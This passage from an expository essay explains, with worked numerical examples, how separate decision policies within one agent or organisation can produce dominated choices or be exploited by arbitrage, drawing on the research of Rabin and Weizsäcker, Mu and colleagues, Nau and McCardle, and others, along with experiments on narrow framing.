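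The argument assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. It doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so it also covers theories in which people give small probabilities too much weight.

An agent is therefore safe only if adding a fixed sum to a gamble never changes its risk premium. Among agents that maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion meet this condition, including risk-neutral agents, whose premium is always zero, and risk-seeking agents with a negative coefficient. Rabin and Weizsäcker add that these agents never choose a dominated combination when the risks are independent, because the best choice in one decision doesn't depend on the risks taken in others.

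An agent that is safe in this way places little extra value on large gains. With *r* = 0.02, it values a coin flip for $1 million or nothing at $34.66, barely more than a flip for $100. Economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion isn't the best description of how people choose, and it would be an odd rule for a company to apply at all stakes.

The size of the possible loss depends on how far the agent's preferences are from this family. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure this as the horizontal distance, in dollars, between the agent's utility curve and the closest CARA curve over a range of payoffs. Some pair of choices within that range will always cost the agent almost that much. For many common forms of utility, the distance grows without limit as the range widens. For example, an agent that counts losses double has a risk premium of $25 for a coin flip that wins or loses $100,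 but none if we add $100 to both payoffs. With $10,000 in place of each $100, the difference grows to $2,500. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept, however, that people are less likely to judge decisions in isolation when the amounts are very large.

Giving some weight to the total doesn't remove the danger either. Suppose an agent scores each combination of choices partly by the utility of the total and partly by the sum of the utilities of the separate results. If the separate results have any weight, even 1%, and the utility function is outside the CARA family, some pair of decisions leads the agent to choose a dominated combination. Part of the reason is that when one combination is better than the other by only a tiny amount, the utility of the total is nearly the same for both, so the separate results decide between them. A full proof must also show that the agent doesn't prefer both sure amounts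 or both gambles.

These theorems show that harmful pairs of decisions exist, but not that they are common. However, an agent that faces many varied decisions needs to meet only one such pair to end up with a worse overall result than it could have had. This is because reversing both choices in the pair would improve that result whatever the agent chose elsewhere, provided the risks are independent.

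### When two policies belong to one organisation

A decomposed agent can have a different attitude to risk in each domain. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bank where a trader chooses between two futures contracts on pigs and an administrator chooses between two insurance policies for the bank's building. The contracts have nothing to do with the building, so letting the two employees decide without consulting each other seems harmless.

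Mu and colleagues ask which preferences guarantee that the pair of options the employees reject never dominates the pair they choose. They assume that each employee prefers any gamble with a little money added to the same gamble without it, and that a strict preference survives a small enough change in the payoffs. They find that the two employees must have identical preferences and must rank gambles by certainty equivalents that add up across independent gambles.

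To see why the preferences must be identical, suppose the trader likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, while the administrator strictly prefers *Y* to *X*. The administrator would still choose *Y* if *X* came with a small extra amount, say $2. The trader would choose *X* over *Y* minus $1. If each faces an independent version of this choice, the bank ends up with *X* and *Y*, while the rejected options add up to *X* and *Y* plus $1. The two coin flips follow this pattern, because for any sure amount between $28.31 and $43.81, security prefers the money and features prefers the flip.

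Identical preferences don't guarantee joint coherence, as the square-root policies showed. Rabin and Weizsäcker's condition about adding fixed sums doesn't guarantee it either, once we look beyond expected utility. Suppose both policies value a gamble at its median, the middle payoff when we rank the possibilities by size. Adding $10 to every payoff adds $10 to the median, so the risk premium never changes. But if a lottery ticket has a 40% chance of paying $100, its median is zero because it usually pays nothing, while two independent tickets together have a median of $100 because at least one pays 64% of the time.

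The security policy chooses between two tickets and one ticket plus $90. It takes the two tickets, which have the higher median ($100 versus $90). The features policy chooses between $5 and one ticket, and it takes the $5. The company now has two tickets and $5, but the rejected options would have given it two tickets and $90.

The policies lost $85 because they valued a ticket at zero on its own and at $100 when added to another ticket. To avoid this, a policy that is indifferent between two gambles must stay indifferent when we add the same independent gamble to both. Certainty equivalents then add. If a policy values independent gambles *X* at $30 and *Y* at $40, we can replace *X* with $30 and then *Y* with $40 without changing the value of the combination, so the policy must value *X* and *Y* together at $70.

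CARA preferences have this property because, for independent gambles *X* and *Y*, the expected value of exp(−*rX*) × exp(−*rY*) is the product of the two expected values, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. With *r* = 0.02, two independent coin flips for $100 each are worth $56.62 together, twice the value of one.

Mu and colleagues found every other rule with the same property. For any number *a* other than zero, let

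*K*ₐ(*X*) = (1/*a*) ln E[exp(*aX*)].

This is the certainty equivalent of a policy with constant absolute risk aversion of −*a*. As *a* approaches zero, *K*ₐ(*X*) approaches the expected value of *X*, and at the two extremes it approaches the lowest and highest possible payoffs. The safe certainty equivalents Φ(*X*) are all the weighted averages of these values, and nothing else:

Φ(*X*) = ∫ *K*ₐ(*X*) d*μ*(*a*),

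where *μ* spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible values of *a*. Two policies are safe together exactly when both rank gambles by the same Φ.

The company could therefore reconcile its two policies by having both use the average of their old certainty equivalents. Each would value the flip at $36.06, and the company would not have to choose one of the old attitudes to risk over the other. Averages also avoid the strange results that constant absolute risk aversion gives for large stakes. With equal weight on the expected value and the certainty equivalent at *r* = 0.02, a flip for $1 million or nothing is worth about $250,000, while a flip for $100 or nothing is worth $39.16.

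A safe rule can even be cautious about some gambles and risk-seeking about others. Putting half the weight on *a* = 0.02 and half on *a* = −0.02 makes a 1% chance of winning $100 worth about $1.77. An agent following this rule would also pay about $1.77 to remove a 1% chance of losing $100. Both amounts exceed the expected value of $1, so the agent overpays for lottery tickets and insurance. But two such policies cannot combine into a dominated gamble if the risks are independent.

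But a policy that averages different values of *a* doesn't maximise expected utility, because it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's fourth condition, on mixing gambles. If both policies must maximise expected utility, they must have constant absolute risk aversion with the same coefficient.

### What the safe rules assume

All of these guarantees require the risks in different domains to be independent. Suppose both policies have *r* = 0.02, so they would be safe with separate coins. The security policy chooses between a sure $30 and a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. The features policy chooses between a sure $30 and a ticket that pays $100 if *the same* coin lands tails. Each policy values its ticket at $28.31 and takes the sure $30, so the company gets $60 instead of the certain $100 that the two tickets would have paid together.

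Only a policy that values every gamble at its expected value is safe against such cases. Mu and colleagues trace this to de Finetti, who showed that expected value is the only rule of this kind that adds up for all gambles, related or not. Under that rule, each policy would keep its $50 ticket, but the company would give up all caution about risk.

Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, distinguishes two mistakes that lead to the same bad result here. People who bracket narrowly judge each choice alone, even if they know that both tickets depend on one coin. Those who neglect correlation judge the total but treat the tickets as if they depended on separate coins. With *r* = 0.02, someone making this second mistake values the two tickets together at $56.62 and so also takes the $60. Adding up the company's risks in one place therefore helps only if someone tracks how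 they are related.

Many agents judge some decisions together and others separately. A company, for example, might consider security and features jointly but marketing on its own. In a paper from August 2026, Ke and Zhang model this by dividing sources of income into groups, or brackets. The agent finds the certainty equivalent of the total income in each bracket, then adds these certainty equivalents together. The agent's attitude to risk may differ between brackets.

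They prove that if risks can be related in any way, this agent avoids dominated choices only if it has the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser that looks only at total income. If the risks are independent, the only other possibility is that it has the same constant absolute risk aversion in every bracket. So agents that don't judge every decision alone can also make dominated choices.

Larger brackets help because choices considered together in one bracket can't combine into a dominated result. A company that considers security and features together avoids such a result across those two, but not across either one and marketing. Merging brackets can only widen the set of decisions that are protected in this way.

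Ke and Zhang also show that bracketing can make the value of income depend on its source. Under the square-root rule, two independent coin flips in separate brackets, each paying $100 or nothing, are worth $25 each, or $50 in total. If a single source paid the same total, with a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $200, it would be worth $72.86. The agent would give up more than $20 to have the same income come from one source.

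Finally, the guarantee for CARA policies assumes that payoffs have fixed limits or that very large losses are extremely unlikely. If large losses are more common, the expected value of exp(−*rX*) can be infinite, and the policy then gives the gamble no finite price. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that once such gambles are allowed, expected value is again the only safe rule.

### Managers who each refuse a good risk

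Companies often leave investment decisions to managers who each see only a few projects. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and separate from later opportunities. They are too cautious as a result, because they overlook how combining many risks reduces the total risk relative to the amount at stake. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* compares the mistake to thinking about one coin flip when the company will in effect flip 50 coins. It also attributes the caution to loss aversion, the tendency to fear a loss more than one values an equal gain.

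Suppose each of 50 managers can invest $1 million of a company's money in a project that has an even chance of returning $2.5 million or nothing, for a net gain of $1.5 million or a loss of $1 million. The average gain is $250,000. If each manager counts losses double, a project scores 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25, and all 50 managers refuse. If the outcomes are independent, the 50 projects together would gain $12.5 million on average, with about a 6% chance of an overall loss. Counting an overall loss double lowers the score only from 12.5 to about 12.2, so the company would accept all 50 projects if it applied the managers' rule to the total.

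Whether the managers are making a mistake depends on the company's attitude to risk. A company with constant absolute risk aversion values 50 independent projects at 50 times the value of one, so if it would refuse one, it should refuse them all. It would refuse these projects if its risk-aversion coefficient were above about 0.33 per million dollars. Combining the projects does help a company that counts losses double, because together they rarely lose money.

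Kahneman and Lovallo also describe an error in the opposite direction. Managers who look only at the details of their own plan, and not at how similar plans have turned out, become too optimistic about it. A manager who believed the project had a 60% chance of success would score it at 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.1 and accept it. The two errors cancel in this example, so correcting only the optimism would make the company lose a good project.

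Refusing all 50 projects is costly, but it isn't dominated by accepting them, because a company that refuses can't lose anything. However, *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that refusing a small favourable gamble is a dominated choice when the decision-maker already faces enough independent risk of the right kind.

For example, suppose the company's other profits follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thick tails. The chance that they fall below some very low amount *b* is proportional to exp(*b*/*λ*), where *λ* measures how widely they vary. Accepting a project with payoff *X* multiplies this chance by E[exp(−*X*/*λ*)]. If *λ* is $4 million, the factor for one of the managers' projects is

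0.5 × exp(−1.5/4) + 0.5 × exp(1/4) = 0.986.

So accepting the project makes a disastrous year slightly less likely, even though the project may lose money. The theorem also covers less extreme amounts, and it applies here whenever *λ* is above about $3.04 million, which corresponds to a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of about $4.3 million. A company with profits like these should accept the project whatever its attitude to risk, as long as it prefers more money to less.

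The result depends heavily on the shape of the background risk. For a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10, a standard deviation of $156 is enough if the background risk follows a Laplace distribution. Extreme losses are much rarer under a normal distribution, so Mu and colleagues must also assume that wealth can't fall below zero. For someone with average wealth of $100,000, they then need a standard deviation of $3,319.

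### Separate asset managers

Large investment funds divide their decisions in a similar way. A chief investment officer divides the money among several managers, who each invest in one asset class, such as shares or bonds. In *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management*, van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2008) find that this arrangement can be very costly to the officer. They study three causes: the fund loses some of the benefit of spreading its risks, the officer can't observe how willing each manager is to take risks, and the managers may plan over a different period than the fund.

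To see how poorly spread risks cause a loss, suppose a $1 billion fund gives $500 million to each of two managers, who can each invest in their own asset class or hold cash. In either class, each $100 million invested earns an average of $5 million a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Returns are normally distributed, and the fund has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.005 per million dollars. Its certainty equivalent is then the average gain minus half the risk-aversion coefficient times the square of the standard deviation.

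A manager who considers only one class and applies the fund's own attitude to risk will choose *h*, the investment in millions of dollars, to maximise 0.05*h* − 0.0001*h*². The best amount is $250 million, with a certainty equivalent of $6.25 million a year. If the two classes are independent, their certainty equivalents add up to $12.5 million a year, and the fund can't do better.

If the classes tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5, the same investments are worth only $6.25 million in total. Investing about $167 million in each class instead would be worth $8.33 million. By deciding separately, the managers lose a quarter of the value the fund could have had, even though both share its attitude to risk. In this example, the fraction lost is the square of the correlation, so it would be 64% at a correlation of 0.8. However, the managers' choice isn't dominated, because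 investing less also reduces the average gain.

The example also helps explain why Jones, in *The Efficiency of Decentralized Investment Management Systems*, recommends that managers generally act as if they were less risk-averse than the institution, and more risk-averse the larger their portfolio. Relative risk aversion is the coefficient multiplied by the amount managed, so it is 5 for the whole fund but 2.5 for a manager with half the money. A manager who applied the fund's figure of 5 to a $500 million portfolio would invest only half as much as is best for the fund.

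Differences in the managers' attitudes to risk can leave the fund in a dominated position. Suppose the two classes are independent, and one manager has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 while the other has 0.0025. The cautious manager invests $125 million and the bolder one invests all $500 million. Together they earn an average of $31.25 million more than cash, with a standard deviation of $103 million. If each invested about $364 million instead, the standard deviation would be the same and the average would be $36.4 million. The fund therefore gives up an average of about $5.2 million a year for no reduction in risk. The officer can't correct this by looking at either manager's portfolio alone, because each is the best choice given that manager's attitude to risk.

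## How an outsider can profit from policies that disagree

The fund with one cautious and one bold manager gives up $5.2 million a year, but nobody else receives that money. When separate policies also trade with outsiders, an outsider can collect what they lose.

At the software company, a trader buys an engineer-hour from the features policy for 2 computing hours and sells it to the security policy for 4. The agent ends up with the same number of engineer-hours and 2 fewer computing hours, which the trader keeps. At exactly these rates, neither policy gains or loses by its own trade, so the trader has to improve each offer slightly, perhaps by a few seconds of computing time. The arithmetic below mostly leaves out this improvement.

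How much the trader can take depends on whether the two policies spend from one pot or hold separate stocks.

### One pot or two stocks

Suppose both policies trade from the whole pot of 100 computing hours and 10 engineer-hours, and their exchange rates stay at 4 and 2. After the features policy sells, the pot holds 102 computing hours and 9 engineer-hours. After the security policy buys, it holds 98 and 10. The trader can then start again, and after 50 rounds the computing hours are gone. (A trader who sells to security first has to stop after 49 rounds, because the last 2 computing hours can't pay for another engineer-hour.)

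If each policy scores the whole pot, its own trades never lower its score. The features policy starts at 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 and is still at 102 + 2 × 9 = 120 after its sale. The security policy's purchase then lowers the features score to 118. The security score falls from 140 to 138 when the features policy sells, and stays there when the security policy buys. Each policy loses 2 points a round through the other's trade.

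The cycle can continue even if exchange rates vary with the pot. Suppose that, while the pot holds 10 engineer-hours, the security policy's rate is 4% of the computing hours left and the features policy's rate is 2%. Both rates fall as the pot drains, but the security policy's rate stays twice as high. Each round takes about 2% of the remaining computing hours, so after 50 rounds just over a third of the original hours are left.

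Now suppose each policy holds its own half of the budget, 50 computing hours and 5 engineer-hours. At fixed rates, the cycle stops after five rounds, when the features policy has no engineer-hours left to sell. The trader has gained 10 computing hours. The security policy has 30 computing hours and 10 engineer-hours, for a score of 70, and the features policy has 60 computing hours, for a score of 60. Both scores are the same as at the start. The company has lost 10 computing hours without harming either goal, because the engineer-hours went to the policy that values them more. When the policies swapped the same five engineer-hours directly, at 3 computing hours per engineer-hour, their scores rose to 75 and 65. Here the trader has taken that combined gain of 10 points.

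With diminishing returns, the cycle ends sooner. Suppose a policy's exchange rate falls by half a computing hour for each engineer-hour it gains and rises by the same amount for each one it gives up. The rates start at 4 for security and 2 for features, and meet at 3 after two engineer-hours have moved from features to security. The first engineer-hour is worth 3.75 computing hours to security and 2.25 to features, so the trader can make a profit of 1.5 on it. The second is worth 3.25 to security and 2.75 to features, so the profit is 0.5. If the policies had traded the two engineer-hours with each other at a rate of 3, each would have gained one point, and their combined gain would again equal the trader's total profit.

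Giving each policy its own budget of hours limits the loss, because a policy can then spend only its own hours and never accepts a trade that lowers its score. When the policies share one budget, each also spends hours that the other needs for its own plan.

### Either a sure loss or one set of prices

Nau and McCardle prove a theorem that tells us when a set of acceptable trades is open to this kind of profit. Write each trade as a list of changes, with one entry for each resource. For bets, the entries are the payoffs in each possible outcome. Assume that the agent will accept small multiples of any acceptable trade, and that trades are additive. Then exactly one of two things is true:

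- Some combination of the acceptable trades adds up to a sure loss.
- There is one set of prices, none of them negative, at which every acceptable trade is worth at least zero.

In betting, prices are probabilities, and a sure loss means losing money in every outcome. For resources, ending up with less of the resource that serves as money and no more of any other is enough to count as a sure loss.

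Both can't be true, because if such prices exist, every combination of the trades is also worth at least zero, while a sure loss would have a negative value. Nau and McCardle show that at least one must be true by using the geometry behind the earlier result about weights. The possible combinations of trades form a convex region, and so do the sure losses. If the two regions don't overlap, we can place a flat surface between them, and its slope gives the prices.

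For the software company, measure value in computing hours and let *p* be the value of an engineer-hour. Under the security policy, the company gives 4 computing hours for one engineer-hour. This trade is worth *p* − 4 to the company, so it avoids a loss only if *p* is at least 4. Under the features policy, the company gives one engineer-hour for 2 computing hours. This trade is worth 2 − *p*, so it avoids a loss only if *p* is at most 2. No value of *p* meets both conditions, and the two trades together lose the company 2 computing hours whatever *p* is.

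Comparing the policies two at a time can miss a way to profit from them. Suppose the security policy gives 4 computing hours for an engineer-hour, the features policy gives up an engineer-hour for $100, and a purchasing policy pays $100 for 3 computing hours. For any two of these policies, we can find prices that suit both. But an outsider can buy an engineer-hour from features for $100, exchange it with security for 4 computing hours, sell 3 of those to purchasing for $100, and keep the fourth. This is like the pizza cycle, except that each step depends on a different policy.

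*Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) describes how to search for such combinations by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Each acceptable trade becomes one row of a table, and the program finds either a suitable set of prices or a weighted sum of the trades that is a sure loss. A spreadsheet's solver can handle small problems.

The policies don't need to agree on an exact price to prevent an outsider from profiting. Nau and McCardle allow an agent to buy only below one price and sell only above a higher one. For example, suppose security buys engineer-hours at up to 3 computing hours and sells them at 5 or more, while features buys at up to 1 and sells at 3.5 or more. Any price between 3 and 3.5 is compatible with both policies, so an outsider can't profit. Nau and McCardle think gaps between buying and selling prices are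 normal, since otherwise any two people who met would find something to trade or bet on.

### Why economists call it Pareto optimality

According to Nau and McCardle, the no-arbitrage condition is what welfare economists call Pareto optimality, which means that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If an outsider can profit from trades that every policy accepts, the agent could give that profit to the policies instead and make at least one better off. Conversely, if another division of the budget would help one policy and hurt none, an outsider could arrange it and keep part of the benefit as a fee.

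When policies hold separate stocks, the matching theorem requires a policy's own value for a resource to equal the price only if the policy has some left. A policy that has run out can value the resource below the price. After the five swaps, the price of an engineer-hour is 4, and an engineer-hour is still worth 4 to security but only 2 to features. Nobody can profit from the difference, because features has no engineer-hours to sell.

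Nau's book applies the same standard to individuals, small groups of competitors and whole markets, which is that none of them should give an observer a riskless profit. So we can test a decomposed agent without first deciding whether it is one agent or several. In a draft finance textbook, Skiadas treats the outsider as a market maker, who profits by arranging trades among several agents.

### When the policies disagree about probabilities

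The same trader can profit from two different estimates of one probability. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain supplier goes bankrupt this year. Under its purchasing policy, the company estimates the chance at 60% and buys the ticket for 60 cents. Under its insurance policy, it estimates the chance at 40% and sells the ticket for 40 cents. The trader buys at 40 cents, sells at 60, and keeps 20 cents whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt. If it does, the trader collects $1 from the company and pays it back.

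Feinberg and Scarsini (2003), in *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, calculate how much an outsider can make from any number of risk-neutral agents with different beliefs. Their outsider only sells tickets, and does best by selling a ticket on each outcome to the agent who thinks that outcome most likely. If *pᵢ*(*ω*) is the probability that agent *i* gives to outcome *ω*, the sure profit for each dollar that the outsider commits to pay is

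*r* = Σ_*ω* maxᵢ *pᵢ*(*ω*) − 1.

For the two policies above, the profit is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The outsider sells one policy a ticket on bankruptcy and the other a ticket on survival, as in Kotawala's election example. The profit is zero only if all the agents have the same beliefs, and it can be large when many of them are confident. If three policies are each 80% sure of a different one of three outcomes, they will pay a total of $2.40 for three tickets, only one of which will pay out $1.

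Feinberg and Scarsini suggest that the agents could adopt a joint belief by dividing each outcome's highest probability by the sum of those highest probabilities. If one agent gives two outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and another gives them 1/2 each, the joint belief is 3/7 and 4/7. Only under this belief is the outsider's best expected profit against the old beliefs no more than the sure profit, which here is 1/6 of a dollar for each dollar committed. Feinberg and Scarsini don't claim that it is the right belief to hold.

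Policies can disagree even if they never estimate the probability of the same event. *Should we agree?* (2022), a series of blog posts on the rationality of groups, counts a group's beliefs as coherent if a single probability function fits all of them, even when the members consider different questions. Suppose the security policy puts the chance of a data breach at 50%, while the features policy puts the chance of a breach or an outage at 30%. These estimates are inconsistent because the second chance can't be lower than the first. A trader can sell security a ticket that pays $1 if there is a breach for 50 cents, and buy from features a ticket that pays $1 if there is a breach or an outage for 30 cents. The trader makes 20 cents if there is a breach or if nothing happens, and $1.20 if there is only an outage. As *Should we agree?* points out, sure-loss bets work the same way against two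 people who disagree as against one person with inconsistent beliefs.

To rule out a profit for an outsider, however, the policies' betting prices have to agree, and these depend on more than belief. Nau and McCardle show that a small bet's price reflects the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. Suppose a policy assigns a 60% probability to a bankruptcy, but an extra dollar is worth only two-thirds as much to it if the bankruptcy happens, because it would already be making money from other bets. The weights on bankruptcy and no bankruptcy are then equal (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4), so the policy will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bankruptcy happens. Another policy that assigns a 50% probability and values a dollar equally either way will pay the same, so an outsider can't profit from these two even though their beliefs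 differ. Two policies with identical beliefs can still offer a profit if they differ in how much an extra dollar is worth to them in each outcome.

When policies that value engineer-hours differently swap them, both goals benefit. But if the purchasing policy buys the bankruptcy ticket from the insurance policy for 50 cents because they disagree about the probability of bankruptcy, each expects to gain 10 cents, while the company has only made a bet with itself. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade is clearly desirable when it comes from different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but that when it comes from incompatible beliefs, at least one side may be mistaken. They would count a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could also justify it for every party. The ticket sale fails this test because no probability makes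 the ticket worth more than 50 cents to the buyer and less than 50 cents to the seller. Letting policies trade can therefore correct a poor division of hours, but it doesn't show which estimate the company should use.

### Whether the trades add up

The argument for a sure loss combines trades that the policies accepted separately. In a 1986 article, *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person may accept each of several bets on its own and still refuse them as a package.

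*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) illustrates the objection with a traveller who has $2. The bus home costs $1, but the traveller would rather take a $6 cab. The traveller finds it attractive to risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a 6, and finds the same bet on a 5 attractive too, but won't take both bets because losing both would mean walking home.

Armendt replies that the size of the stakes usually causes the trouble in such cases. Someone who minds losing $2 more than twice as much as losing $1 should also refuse to double either bet. The example therefore counts against the assumption that people accept the same odds at any stake. Bets of a few cents avoid the problem because they don't put the bus fare at risk. This reply doesn't cover every case, since Armendt accepts that someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together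 cover the same risks.

Skyrms gives a different answer in *Coherence*. A sow and a boar may be worth more together than separately, but we can allow for this by measuring payoffs in utility instead of in animals. Skyrms compares the objection to arguing that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water added to a quart of alcohol makes less than two quarts of liquid. This reply helps defend the laws of probability, but it makes additivity true by definition, so it doesn't help a trader who has to deal in real goods.

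The objection is much weaker for a decomposed agent, because nobody evaluates the bets together. If one policy controlled the traveller's bet on a 6 and another controlled the bet on a 5, each would risk $1, even though the traveller would have refused the two bets together. The traveller would then usually have to walk.

Keeping trades small still matters, because a small trade barely changes the rates for the next one. In the example with diminishing returns, moving a tenth of an engineer-hour changes each policy's rate by only 0.05, which leaves a gap of 1.9 between the rates.

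### Why seeing the trader coming may not help

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, accepts that values need not add up, and argues that a sure-loss scheme works only against someone who decides on each offer separately. An agent that can do the arithmetic and prefers more to less would never choose the whole package if it considered the offers together. The software company's agent would see that refusing both trades leaves it 2 computing hours better off than accepting both.

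A trader can profit from the two policies even if each knows about the other's trade. Suppose the policies share one budget, and the trader offers features 2.1 computing hours for an engineer-hour and offers security an engineer-hour for only 3.9 computing hours. The trader already has a spare engineer-hour, so each offer holds whether or not the other is accepted. The table gives the changes in the two policies' scores.

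| | Features sells | Features refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Security buys | security −1.8, features −1.8 | security +0.1, features −1.9 |
| Security refuses | security −1.9, features +0.1 | no change |

Features scores 0.1 higher by selling and security scores 0.1 higher by buying, whatever the other does. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both trade and lose 1.8 points, although both would have scored higher if neither had traded.

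If the features policy could end the scheme by refusing to sell, looking ahead would protect the pot. It could predict that its sale would lead to security's purchase and a loss of 1.8 points, so it would refuse. Rabinowicz describes the same contrast for one person with circular preferences, such as the pizza eater. A person who looks ahead makes one swap and stops if the trader leaves after the first refusal. But if the trader keeps returning with the same offer, refusing only delays the next swap, and the person can complete the whole cycle, paying for every swap.

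A shared record of trades protects the budget only if the company can use it to refuse one trade because of another. One way to do this is netting, which cancels opposite trades inside the company before an outsider takes part.

The policies must also be willing to trade at the rates their beliefs imply. In *Bets on hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) examine a scheme by which an outsider seems certain to win against a group whose members share goals and starting beliefs but receive different information and decide independently. They find the scheme flawed, and trace the flaw to the idea that a person's degree of belief is the rate at which they would bet. A policy that posts fixed prices and accepts all offers is easier to exploit, because the outsider doesn't have to guess how it will respond.

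To profit, the trader needs access to both policies and must use less than 2 computing hours a round to run the cycle. But the company can lose the same amount even if no single trader sees the whole cycle. If a supplier sells engineer-hours to security for 4 computing hours each and an unrelated customer hires them from features for 2, the company loses 2 computing hours on each matching pair of deals. Neither outsider needs to know about the other or intend to exploit the company.

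### Waste when no trader appears

Skyrms, following Ramsey, treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device that makes a deeper inconsistency visible. An incoherent bookmaker might never meet such a bettor, or might profit from one who takes the losing side of every bet. Armendt calls the underlying fault divided-mind inconsistency, in which someone gives the same thing two different values at the same time and lets both guide their choices. The bettor profits by selling them the thing at the higher value and buying it back at the lower.

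This description fits a shared budget better than separate ones. In a shared budget, the two policies assign different values to the same engineer-hour. When each policy has its own budget, an hour reserved for security and an hour reserved for features are spent on different work, and both values can be correct. The fault is then in how the company divided the hours.

With separate stocks and fixed rates, the trader's arrival makes no difference to either goal:

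| What happens to the equal division | Security score | Features score | Trader's profit in computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| The trader deals with both policies | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| The policies swap with each other at 3 | 75 | 65 | 0 |

The company misses the same ten points in the first two rows. Keeping outsiders away would stop the trader from collecting those points but wouldn't raise either score.

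Rules about who may trade can hide the waste in the same way. Suppose security may sell engineer-hours but not buy them, and features may buy them but not sell them. Security will sell only at 4 computing hours or more, and features will buy only at 2 or less, so a trader who dealt with both would lose computing hours. At any price between 2 and 4, all the permitted trades are worth at least zero, so the policies pass Nau and McCardle's test. Nau and McCardle accordingly claim only that an allocation without arbitrage is Pareto optimal as far as the agents' known preferences show. The equal division is still dominated, because security would give up 4 computing hours for an engineer-hour that features would part with for 2, but the permitted trades don't show this.

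## Narrow framing in people

People pay for many separate decisions out of one income, so psychologists and economists can test whether volunteers have the same problem as the software company. Their experiments show how often people choose a combination of options that is worse than another available combination, and whether they do so because they consider each decision alone.

### Two decisions on one sheet

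In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to imagine the pair of decisions described earlier, with amounts a hundred times as large, and told them to examine both decisions before answering. More than four-fifths took the sure gain, 87% took the risky loss, and 73% did both, although the opposite pair of choices gives the same gamble plus $10. When Tversky and Kahneman used small amounts of real money, 60% chose the dominated pair.

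Rabin and Weizsäcker found a lower rate, 28%, when they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with small real payments. Paying people doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower rate, because 34% chose the dominated pair when the same small amounts were imaginary. The size of the amounts mattered more, since about 60% chose the dominated pair when the imaginary amounts were a hundred times as large, both in the laboratory and in a survey of a representative sample of Americans. In three other pairs of decisions with large imaginary amounts, between 40% and 50% made dominated choices that cost them $50 or $75.

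The lower rate for small amounts could occur even if people judged each decision alone. A narrow bracketer chooses the dominated pair only if they are cautious about gains but not about losses. Someone who doesn't mind risking a few pounds will take the gamble on gains and so avoid the dominated pair.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also showed some participants the four possible combinations as a single choice. Nobody in the laboratory then chose the dominated combination, and in the survey the rate fell from 66% to 6%. The rate fell from 40% to 3% in a second example, but only from 50% to 29% in a third, which Rabin and Weizsäcker say they can't explain. Apart from that third example, nearly everyone preferred the better combination once they could see it, so the separate choices were a mistake by their own standards.

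Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and estimated that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, compared with 83% in a 2007 version of their paper. No group they examined had more than 22% broad bracketers, and education had no significant effect on how often people made dominated choices. But the model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, so real differences in that attitude could distort the estimate.

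In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated this experiment and six others from Read, Loewenstein and Rabin's review with 896 Americans. They confirmed that people choose better when they pick between two packages instead of making two decisions. This was true even when the packages listed the gains and losses separately and participants had to add them up themselves, so difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

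Six of the seven results held up. In the exception, participants could take an imaginary bet on each of five days, with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. Those who decided about all five bets at once were no more likely to accept the first than those who decided about one day at a time. This counts against the idea that a company can make its managers bolder just by showing them several projects together.

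### Testing each person for both kinds of bracketing

A person who compares total outcomes and prefers more money would never choose the dominated pair, so that choice rules out broad bracketing. It doesn't prove narrow bracketing, because someone who answered at random or misread the sheet could also make it. Narrow bracketing can explain any of the four combinations of answers, given some attitude to gains and losses, so no combination could count against it. We also can't tell how the people who avoided the dominated pair made their choices.

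Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that can rule out either kind of bracketing for each participant. Students in Canada made five decisions on paper, each with one or two parts, and received payment for one decision chosen at random. In the experiment on risk, which had 99 participants, one decision had these parts:

- Divide 10 tokens between asset A, which pays $1 a token if a die shows 1 to 3, and asset B, which pays $1.20 a token if it shows 4 to 6.
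- Divide 16 tokens between asset C, which pays $1 a token if the die shows 1 to 3, and asset D, which pays $1 a token if it shows 4 to 6.

The most common answer put 4 tokens in A, 6 in B, and 8 each in C and D. This pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. Putting all 10 of the first part's tokens in B, with 12 in C and 4 in D, would have paid these participants $12 or $16. A token adds more to the high-roll payoff in the first part than in the second, so they should have put all 10 tokens in B before putting any in D. A cautious person could have guaranteed $14 by putting 10 tokens in B, 14 in C and 2 in D.

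Only 12 of the 99 participants chose a total that no other available total dominated. Yet most disliked risk. Ellis and Freeman found that 69 participants divided the tokens equally when the 16-token part appeared as a separate decision. Participants spread their risk within each part instead of across both.

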